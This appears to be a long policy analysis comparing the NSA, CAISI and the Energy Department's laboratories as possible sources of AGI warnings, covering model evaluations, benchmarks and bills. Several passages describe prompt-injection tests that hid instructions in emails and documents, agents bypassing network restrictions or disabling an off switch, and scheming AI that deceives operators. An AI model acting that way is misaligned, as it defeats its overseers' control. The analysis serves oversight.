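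On August 27, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference that "we want access to all the models." He described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased system. Defense One noted that "access" could mean anything from using a company's online service to running a model on government computers, and that his remarks did not show that the program was fully working.

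The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. No company or official appears to have publicly confirmed that a model has gone through the framework. The December 2 joint statement on cryptography shows that companies do bring worrying findings to the NSA, but it isn't clear that the framework was involved in that case.

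The government's conduct before August is a better guide to how it might behave. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes eight weeks of informal practice without published criteria. During that time, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before a wider launch. De Mooy suspects that companies went along because resisting would have been worse for them. If she is right, the NSA's access may be better than one would expect from a voluntary scheme, but that access depends on a White House willing to apply pressure.

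### What one agency could combine

Judging AI progress well requires people who understand the models, information about foreign laboratories, and access to American models before their public release. The NSA is the only agency that can plausibly claim to have all three.

This would help most with a breakthrough in China, because the NSA could provide what the council lacks, a comparison with unreleased American models. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which Chinese engineers boast that their new model can break into a well-defended network in an hour. If NSA staff have already watched an unreleased American model do the same in ten minutes, they can tell the president that China is catching up but isn't ahead. An analyst with only the intercept might wrongly warn that China has taken the lead.

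The agency already reports on foreign AI. On September 8, 2026, the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is directly relevant to warning, because when a Chinese model improves suddenly by copying an American one, the improvement is weak evidence of how soon its makers could pull ahead by themselves.

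The NSA also has staff who use frontier models for difficult work. It has been experimenting with Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from public release because of its hacking ability. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the agency uses it to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Defense One. The agency was bringing in about six Anthropic engineers to help it use the model, according to Small Wars Journal's 2026 summary of *Financial Times* reporting. People who use a model for real work every day learn things that a test score doesn't show, such as where it stops before finishing a task.

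The center might even help with a loss of control. On October 20, 2026, the NSA (2026) announced its part in the guidance on control incidents, and gave as examples agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data, or exploit vulnerabilities to gain access. NSA staff already look for human intruders who do these things. The agency would probably quickly notice an agent that spread through military networks, but not one that stayed inside a company's own data center.

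Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has supported part of this case. He said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyber defense, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also thought the Commerce Department should have a role, so he was not asking for the NSA to be in sole charge.

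### A benchmark for hacking only

The most serious objection is that a model can be very good at hacking without being close to AGI. Section 3 covers only "advanced cyber capabilities."

This makes a designation a weak indicator that AGI is near. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leading laboratory's next model would cross the threshold in 95% of cases in which AGI arrives within a year and 60% of cases in which it doesn't. An analyst who began with a 5% chance of AGI within a year would raise it to about 8% on learning of the designation. Defense One already describes a "growing family" of models with abilities like those of Mythos, and each crossing becomes less informative as more models cross the threshold.

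On the day the order came out, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, welcomed it but raised this problem. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection by Rosen and O'Brien, Theo Bearman argued that the government should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and how much a model speeds up research and development by itself. O'Brien wanted the NSA to include models that companies never intend to release, because companies may keep some of their best models private to speed up their own AI research.

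Bearman also doubted that 30 days would always be enough. Outside evaluators who work with AI companies have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they had. The Congressional Research Service likewise warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the reviews are too short.

A defender could reply that hacking is a better proxy for general ability than it seems. To break into a large network without help, a model has to plan, recover from mistakes and work for hours toward a distant goal, all of which also matter in AI research. The order requires officials to maintain the benchmark, so they could add longer and harder tasks as models improve. The benchmark would be a much more useful indicator if the NSA recorded how long a model could keep up an attack by itself, not just whether it passed the threshold.

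That reply is reasonable for autonomy, but it doesn't address biology or how much of a company's research its AI does. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, covers more subjects, and the NSA could use its results. But the NSA would then rely on another office for the evidence most relevant to AGI.

### One official as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026) objects to section 3 of the order, which its author, Mingyan Liu, reads as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. She argues that this weakens the scheme's credibility because nobody outside the process has the expertise and standing to catch a mistake. If the NSA's testers overlooked a new method of attack, for example, a model that excelled at it could fall below the threshold, and the same people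 would confirm the result.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from among its federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit organizations that work for the government under long-term agreements. She suggests four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
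- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All have secure buildings, Defense Department contracts, and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to the government's program for approving cloud services and accepts that it would take time and money. NIST would separately publish the first public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

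The proposal deals well with pressure from AI companies but less well with pressure from the government. Liu counts the centers' existing relationships with the agencies that do the benchmarking as an advantage, but an assessor that depends on the Defense Department for contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of the department, that its test is wrong. Outside assessors would also check only a cyber benchmark, so they would make the NSA's judgments about hacking more reliable but wouldn't help it judge progress toward AGI.

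Defenders can cite the director's duty to consult three officials outside the Defense Department, but those officials can't overrule him. Defenders might also argue that one person should decide whether to issue a warning, because a committee with a veto could delay it until it's no longer useful. That supports giving the director the final word, as Liu's proposal largely does, but it doesn't justify having him write the test as well.

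The NSA also has a stake in the results because it uses the models it judges. An agency that relies on Mythos to break into foreign networks might be slow to tell the president that such a model is too dangerous to deploy. The agency can also lose access to these models through White House action. During the dispute over export controls, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, Defense One reported.

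### Secrecy and accountability

It would be hard to hold the NSA accountable for a missed warning when the test, the threshold and the scores are all secret. Hickok notes that Trump did not require unclassified summaries for Congress, gave no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and left the public unable to use freedom of information requests. She is also troubled that an intelligence agency will help decide which outside organizations get early access to the best models.

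Secrecy can make a warning hard to verify, as an episode in June 2026 showed. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him Mythos got into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist repeated the remark, and alarm spread online. The magazine's defense editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was an exercise to test the security of internal networks (Defense One, 2026). Outsiders could not tell which account was closer to the truth. Congress still had some oversight, since the director had briefed a senator.

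De Mooy accepts that the government can reasonably review powerful models before release, but thinks the government could disclose more without giving away its methods. For decades, export control rules listed the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels that would trigger a review, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could likewise announce that they will review any model that can carry out a certain kind of attack without human help, and keep the tests secret.

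The Semafor columnist defends the secrecy, conceding that it doesn't inspire confidence but arguing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because nobody can certify a model as safe. The columnist sees the scheme mainly as a way to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could be valuable for both cyber attack and defense and is worth keeping private.

This is a fairly good answer for warning the president, who can read classified reports. But if the director misses something, the public may never learn that he had the evidence. A published threshold would at least let people ask afterward why he didn't act.

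### Staff and computing power

The NSA's technical advantage is also smaller than it was. By December 2025 it had met a goal of cutting 2,000 people (Nextgov/FCW, *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say*, 2025). The Record reported that the agency also went almost a year without a permanent director and that thousands of career staff left. The public figures don't show how many of the people who left worked on AI.

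Computing power is another limit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were especially short of top-tier chips because they had not set aside enough money in past years for facilities to house them. Thorough tests of a frontier model require running it many times, and the largest models need the newest hardware. Some of the NSA's expertise may also be on loan from Anthropic, which has engineers at the agency and whose models the agency would have to judge.

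Conditions have improved since Kosiba arrived in January and the Senate confirmed Rudd in March. In September the NSA announced a plan to create five mission centers, including one for AI and one for China, with work due to start in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*). Public accounts don't make clear whether the new centers will replace the existing divisions or sit on top of them, or where the AI Security Center will fit. For emergencies, O'Brien and his colleagues recommend a reserve of AI experts who already hold security clearances, because the government's usual hiring and clearance process is too slow.

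## The case for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) exists mainly to measure what AI models can do. Its mandate covers hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and five companies that build leading American models have agreed to let it examine those models. Its supporters, including OpenAI, tend to ask for it to get more money rather than a duty to warn the president.

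### From safety institute to industry's contact

The Commerce Department set up the center inside NIST in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference less reliable than official records. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, after Trump took office.

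On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) interpreted this as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

NIST (2025) told its staff that Lutnick wanted the center to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. A company with a worrying test result would then know which office to call first, but it would not be required to call. The Commerce Department kept the center within NIST and told it to work with the intelligence agencies and the departments of defense, energy and homeland security. The department also told the center to protect American technology from "burdensome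 and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the same office tests the industry's products and defends its interests abroad.

In late September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to use his term "super intelligence" in most documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI's name changed again that year, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are nearly the same as before.

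### What the agreements provide

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST didn't explain what had changed.

The agreements let the center test a model before and after its public release. Testing after release is useful because developers update their models and users find better ways to prompt them. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

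Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, which matters a lot for warning. If a tester asks an ordinary commercial model how to make a virus more contagious and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked but not whether the model could have answered correctly. A criminal who got around the safeguards, or a spy who stole the model, would find out.

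The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. A good test question about nerve agents might reveal which production methods worry the government, so officials can't type it into a company's public website. The center's duty is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it would probably need the NSA or the Energy Department for much of the classified work.

The center already convenes an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). When the Commerce Department created it in November 2024, its members included the NSA and ten Energy Department laboratories. The taskforce's experts give the center regular feedback, and evaluators from other agencies can take part in its tests. An NSA specialist could, for example, point out that a model had found a flaw by a method that foreign hackers already use. TRAINS is the closest thing the government has to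 a regular meeting of the offices that might issue the warning, but its published task is to help with testing.

The center is also looking for ways to test what companies won't share. In March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping the data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). These methods might eventually help test models that a company uses only internally, which ordinary pre-release testing can miss.

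### How the center tested GLM-5.2

The center has published few of its evaluations. The fullest recent one covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The center completed its report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on July 8, and NIST published the findings on July 17.

The testers downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers they controlled, so Z.ai could not see the questions or alter the model during the tests. They used a compressed version, which appeared to be the one Z.ai offers to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up correctly. They ran the American models through the developers' online services, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off for the capability tests.

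The main results cover nine benchmarks. In the two hacking tests, models had to exploit known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser (ExploitBench) and solve security puzzles (CTF-Archive). In the two software tests, they had to rewrite programs in another programming language (PortBench) and repair real bugs (SWE-bench Verified). The other five consist of science questions and problems from high school mathematics competitions.

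| Benchmark (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
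| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The standard errors run up to about 5 points, so many of the small gaps mean little. Every model scored at least 95% on the mathematics competitions, so these can no longer show which of the strong models is better. The testers used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower even on these competitions.

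To combine the results, the center used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and estimates the chance that the model solves the task as

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

The testers fitted *θ* and *δ* to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, including several older ones. They then put ability on a scale where 400 more points means ten times the odds of success. If a model solves half the tasks of some difficulty, a model 400 points above it should solve about 91% of them.

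By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. On a separate scale for hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. In April, the center had placed another Chinese model about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

The overall score leaves out a lot because it reduces ability to one number. GLM-5.2 came close to Mythos Preview in science and mathematics but scored about half as much on PortBench, so Z.ai was not six months behind at everything. The gap also compares release dates, and American companies may have had better models that they hadn't released.

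Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software benchmark that the center built itself, whose questions the model could not have seen in training, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Such tests are useful for warning because an official who believed Z.ai might have told the president that China had nearly caught up.

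The center also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to build exploits in ten longer tasks that stated no bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The testers also tried to hijack it by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events or documents that it read. Publicly known attacks of this kind never worked, but it resisted the center's own tailored attacks less well than the American models did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals.

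The scores probably understate what the model could do, because the testers capped the computing budget for each task and a government that wanted to break into a particular network could spend much more. None of the nine benchmarks measures how much of a company's AI research a model could do.

### Why the testers might make good warners

The center is better placed than any other candidate to notice a breakthrough inside an American company. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind is about to release a model that can do most of a researcher's job, the center's staff may be the first people in government to use it. They also see several companies' models, so they can tell whether a sudden improvement comes from a discovery by one company or one they have all made.

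The Center for AI Standards and Innovation can compare American and foreign models on the same tasks, which the National Intelligence Council can't easily do. The center's duties include assessing "the state of international AI competition," which is close to the net assessment that the Special Competitive Studies Project wanted from the council. Its evaluations could also prevent a harmful false alarm about China, as the check on Z.ai's coding claim suggests.

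The center has also become faster at publishing evaluations. It published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025, about eight months after R1 surprised officials. The GLM-5.2 report took about three weeks. A foreign company's release of a powerful open-weight model should therefore be less likely to surprise the government now, if officials read the center's reports.

Outsiders can check some of the center's work, since several of its benchmarks are public and it explains how it combines the scores. The center doesn't use the models to spy, so it doesn't share the NSA's incentive to play down the danger of a useful hacking tool. However, Executive Order 14409 gives NIST only a consulting role in the classified benchmark.

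### A small office without a permanent head

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Even if a skilled employee cost only $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, its whole budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Associated Press called the center "tiny" but did not give a headcount. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams as of April 2026, including ones for cyber, chemistry and biology, and AI agent security.

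The staff also have other work. In 2026 the center started a project on standards for AI agents and a partnership with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, on evaluating AI systems. Warning is hard to combine with such tasks because someone has to keep reviewing the evidence even when nothing seems to be happening.

The center's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, but he lost the job within days. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that he was removed after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) gives a softer account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Her sources said the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process,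 and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

Both accounts are bad for a warning office. People who have trained frontier models are most likely to recognize an important change in such models, and most of these people have worked for one of a few companies. A director from Anthropic would have had a conflict of interest when testing its models or its rivals', but the government could have handled that by keeping him out of those decisions.

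Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on July 20 after three months in the job. The department gave no reason and promised to name a new director in the coming weeks, according to Quartz (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 3, took over as acting head. He still held both jobs in November.

The White House has also taken a larger part in running the center. In October it planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays reporting by The Information. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems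 with the Commerce Department. Losing three senior people could seriously reduce a small office's expertise, even if they remain in charge of its work.

By August members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to the Associated Press. The center did contribute to the October guidance on control incidents, but in late November its web page still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as its news. The president may not have lost much if the center is still testing models and briefing officials privately, but outsiders can no longer check whether it would recognize a major advance.

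### No statute, no spies and no power to insist

The Commerce Department created the center, and Secretary Lutnick reorganized and renamed it by announcement. A future secretary could close it just as easily, whereas closing the NSA or ODNI would be far harder. If the center closed, it could no longer be held accountable for a missed warning. The risk of closure also makes hiring harder, since a researcher leaving a well-paid job at an AI company would reasonably ask whether the center will still exist in two years.

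The center doesn't collect intelligence. Its testers could study GLM-5.2 only because Z.ai let anyone download it. The center is supposed to coordinate with the intelligence agencies. They could tell it about a secret model, but they would decide what to share.

An even bigger problem is that companies volunteer for the tests and decide when to submit a model. They have little reason to refuse a test that does them no harm and lets them say the government examined their product. They have a much better reason to delay if the results might lead the president to restrict the model. The first serious warning could therefore make other companies less willing to cooperate.

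The center's silence should reassure officials less if companies don't show it all their models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some company has a dangerous model, and that the center catches 90% of the dangerous models it sees and never raises a false alarm. If companies show it every model, its silence lowers the chance to about 1%. If they show it only half of the dangerous models, its silence lowers the chance to about 6%, which should still worry an official whose warning threshold is 5%.

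Companies have some reasons to cooperate. OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, and the White House can apply pressure, as it did in the weeks before it finalized its testing framework. But Meta, which signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September, was not among the five companies whose agreements NIST mentioned in May.

The accord may also make the center's role less clear. On December 3 the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are setting up or hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that a company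 can't dismiss a federal employee the way it can dismiss an auditor it pays, though this only helps if the employee has access to the model.

The center's mandate could also discourage it from warning about AGI. Its official duties are to focus on "demonstrable risks," such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Testers can demonstrate that a model writes working exploits, but a warning that AGI might arrive within a year would have to rest on trends and incomplete evidence. A cautious director could reasonably conclude that issuing such a warning was outside the center's duties.

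### What Congress could change

Legislation could solve some of these problems. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, and the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Each would have given the center or a similar body a basis in law, but neither was enacted. Such a statute could authorize a steadier budget and prevent a secretary from closing the center. It wouldn't by itself require companies to submit their models or the center to warn anyone.

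A newer bill might matter more for the evidence. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November 2026, according to Politico reporting summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Companies would then have to report on the development that is most important for an AGI warning to cover, whether or not they planned to release anything.

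The bill's prospects are uncertain. Its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and the bill will have to start again if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and may be more receptive. Lau and colleagues don't name the office that would receive the disclosures. If Congress chose CAISI, the center would no longer have to rely on goodwill for its most important information. If Congress chose another agency, that agency would have a better claim to the warning job than CAISI.

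## The case for the Energy Department's laboratories

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed an Energy Department program that would test advanced AI and report to Congress on how close the technology is to superhuman ability. They didn't ask the department to warn the president, so the case for giving it that job also rests on what its laboratories and intelligence office already do.

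### The laboratories and their intelligence office

Contractors such as universities and engineering companies run nearly all of the department's 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the country's nuclear weapons, and Sandia engineers most of their non-nuclear parts. Oak Ridge and Argonne do broader science and run some of the government's largest computers.

The department also has an Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy’s Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (OICI)* (2024) traces the office to the Second World War, when the government wanted to know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb while keeping its own bomb project secret. In 1992 Congress made the office part of the intelligence community.

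The office draws on the laboratories' scientists through 14 field units at laboratories, weapons plants and other sites. Its analysts study foreign nuclear programs, nuclear terrorism and "strategic scientific and technological developments and trends," according to the Department of Energy's *About the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (IN)*. A Chinese laboratory's progress toward AGI would fall under the last of these. Other agencies can also sponsor work at the laboratories under the office's oversight, so the CIA could, for example, pay Livermore scientists to examine a stolen Chinese model.

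### Why weapons scientists might judge AI well

The laboratories' best qualification is their experience judging foreign weapons programs from incomplete evidence. When a government builds a bomb in secret, analysts have to infer its progress from purchases, satellite images and air samples. The department's analysts were right about Iraq's aluminum tubes in 2002 because they knew what a centrifuge needs.

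A large AI project also leaves physical traces. Suppose satellite images and export records suggest that a Chinese company has put 100,000 AI chips in one building. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the company achieves 40% of that in practice, the site performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. People who have built supercomputers can judge whether 40% is realistic and whether the building has enough power and cooling for that many chips.

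This calculation shows what the company could train, but not how well the resulting model would perform. DeepSeek surprised officials partly because its models did so well for their claimed cost, and an analyst who looked only at computing power would probably have underestimated them.

The laboratories also have large computers under government control. In 2019 the department had three of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, according to its own handout (Department of Energy, 2019). The biggest AI companies now have larger data centers for training models, but testing a finished model takes much less computing than training it. A laboratory could run a downloaded or stolen model without any company's help.

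Many laboratory scientists hold clearances for nuclear weapons secrets. CAISI's testers probably need another agency's help whenever a test question would itself reveal a secret. A Los Alamos physicist could write the question, ask the model in a secure building, and recognize a correct answer.

Finally, the laboratories don't sell AI models. A laboratory scientist who concluded that a company's new model was dangerous would not be judging a former employer or a competitor. The NSA would have more to lose from such a finding, since it relies on one of the models it would have to judge.

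### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

The department's best-documented work with an AI company concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give out dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

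After a year of this testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

The NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic couldn't hand over its users' conversations. They therefore tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right on 96.2% of all prompts.

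These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would make no errors on 80 of them about 9% of the time, so the perfect score isn't strong evidence of a low error rate. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful, a 3% error rate would produce more than 30 false alarms for every real one.

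The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the events. A second step, which summarized several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

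Anthropic published much less about what the NNSA's testers had learned, including how much Claude could have helped someone build a weapon. The classifier wouldn't help with a warning of AGI either, since it sorts users' questions and doesn't measure a model's ability. The NNSA's list is more useful as a precedent, because laboratory scientists could turn secret knowledge into a list of warning signs for AI companies to look for in their own research.

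The laboratories no longer have a standing order to do this work. In a 2024 memorandum, Biden told the department to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, and to test modified versions that might perform better. Those requirements lapsed with the rest of the memorandum in June 2026.

A House bill, the ATOMIC Act, would bring the tests back and make them compulsory. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the bill, which would apply to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. The laboratories would check whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information, deceives people, or behaves unpredictably when the stakes are high.

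### The Genesis Mission

The department's main AI job under Trump is to use AI. In section 4(d) of NSPM-11, Trump told the energy secretary to work with other agencies and private companies to build AI tools for national security work through a program called the Genesis Mission. He set no deadline for this and didn't mention warning of AI progress.

In section 4(b), Trump also ordered White House officials to write a plan, in coordination with the energy secretary and others, for high-security AI computing facilities and an "AI test range for national security use cases." A test range at a laboratory would be a good place to study a dangerous model, but the phrase "use cases" suggests that he wanted it mainly for tools the government plans to use.

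Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). Its purpose is to speed up science by combining the laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI. Darío Gil, who directs it as the department's under secretary for science, wants to double the productivity and impact of the country's $1 trillion in annual research spending within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The program started 297 projects in its first year.

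Those projects could produce evidence for a warning. At Oak Ridge, researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates variations of existing code, to the Frontier supercomputer to make scientific programs run faster. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, said the researchers had shortened work that could take months or even years "to something like days" (MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*). Experts still had to test and review the code.

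This is one scientist's estimate for one kind of task. But if the laboratories recorded AI's share of the work in the same way for every project, officials could see how it changed from year to year. The government has few other ways to observe research automation outside the AI companies. The records would be only an indirect sign of AGI, because speeding up a physics program isn't the same as automating AI research.

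### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on September 29, 2025. It would require the energy secretary to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment.

Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. On request, they would have to give the secretary the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), along with details of how they built it. A developer that refused could not release the system and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. At the minimum rate, a year's refusal would cost $365 million, which the largest companies might afford.

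The duty to take part begins before a company releases a model. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a large enough training run, so officials could examine a model that the company was using only for its own research. None of the voluntary arrangements guarantees that access. A company might argue that such a model isn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce," as the definition requires, but the wording about training runs would make that argument harder to win.

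The program would run standardized, classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." Such incidents include:

- loss of control
- use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group
- threats to critical infrastructure
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labor markets
- scheming, which means that the system deceives the people who run it

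Testers would have to try to bypass safeguards using methods at least as strong as those expected in the real world. They would give each company a formal report on the risks they found.

The bill's definition of loss of control is too broad to work well as an indicator because it includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators." A customer service chatbot that offers a forbidden discount would count, as would an agent that disables its own off switch. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA limits control incidents to significant actions, which would produce fewer trivial reports.

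Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight of advanced AI and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to cover trends in what the tested systems can do, including automated AI development, and assess whether any of them approach "artificial superintelligence." The bill defines this as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Matching or exceeding people across most domains is close to most definitions of AGI, so Congress would receive something like a yearly judgment of how near AGI is, along with options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

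That is closer to AGI warning than anything the department does now. But the report would go to Congress once a year, and the secretary would have no duty to tell the president about an alarming result in between. Congress could fix this with a short amendment requiring the secretary to notify the president within a day of a result above an agreed threshold.

The size threshold is harder to fix. A company with a training method ten times as efficient could match today's 10^26-operation systems using 10^25 operations, and would have no duty to show the model to anyone. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

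The bill also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out. The blog called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because the department could punish companies for withholding information, and predicted that full regulation would follow. The description is fair, but the power to punish companies is also why the bill's tests could succeed where voluntary ones fail.

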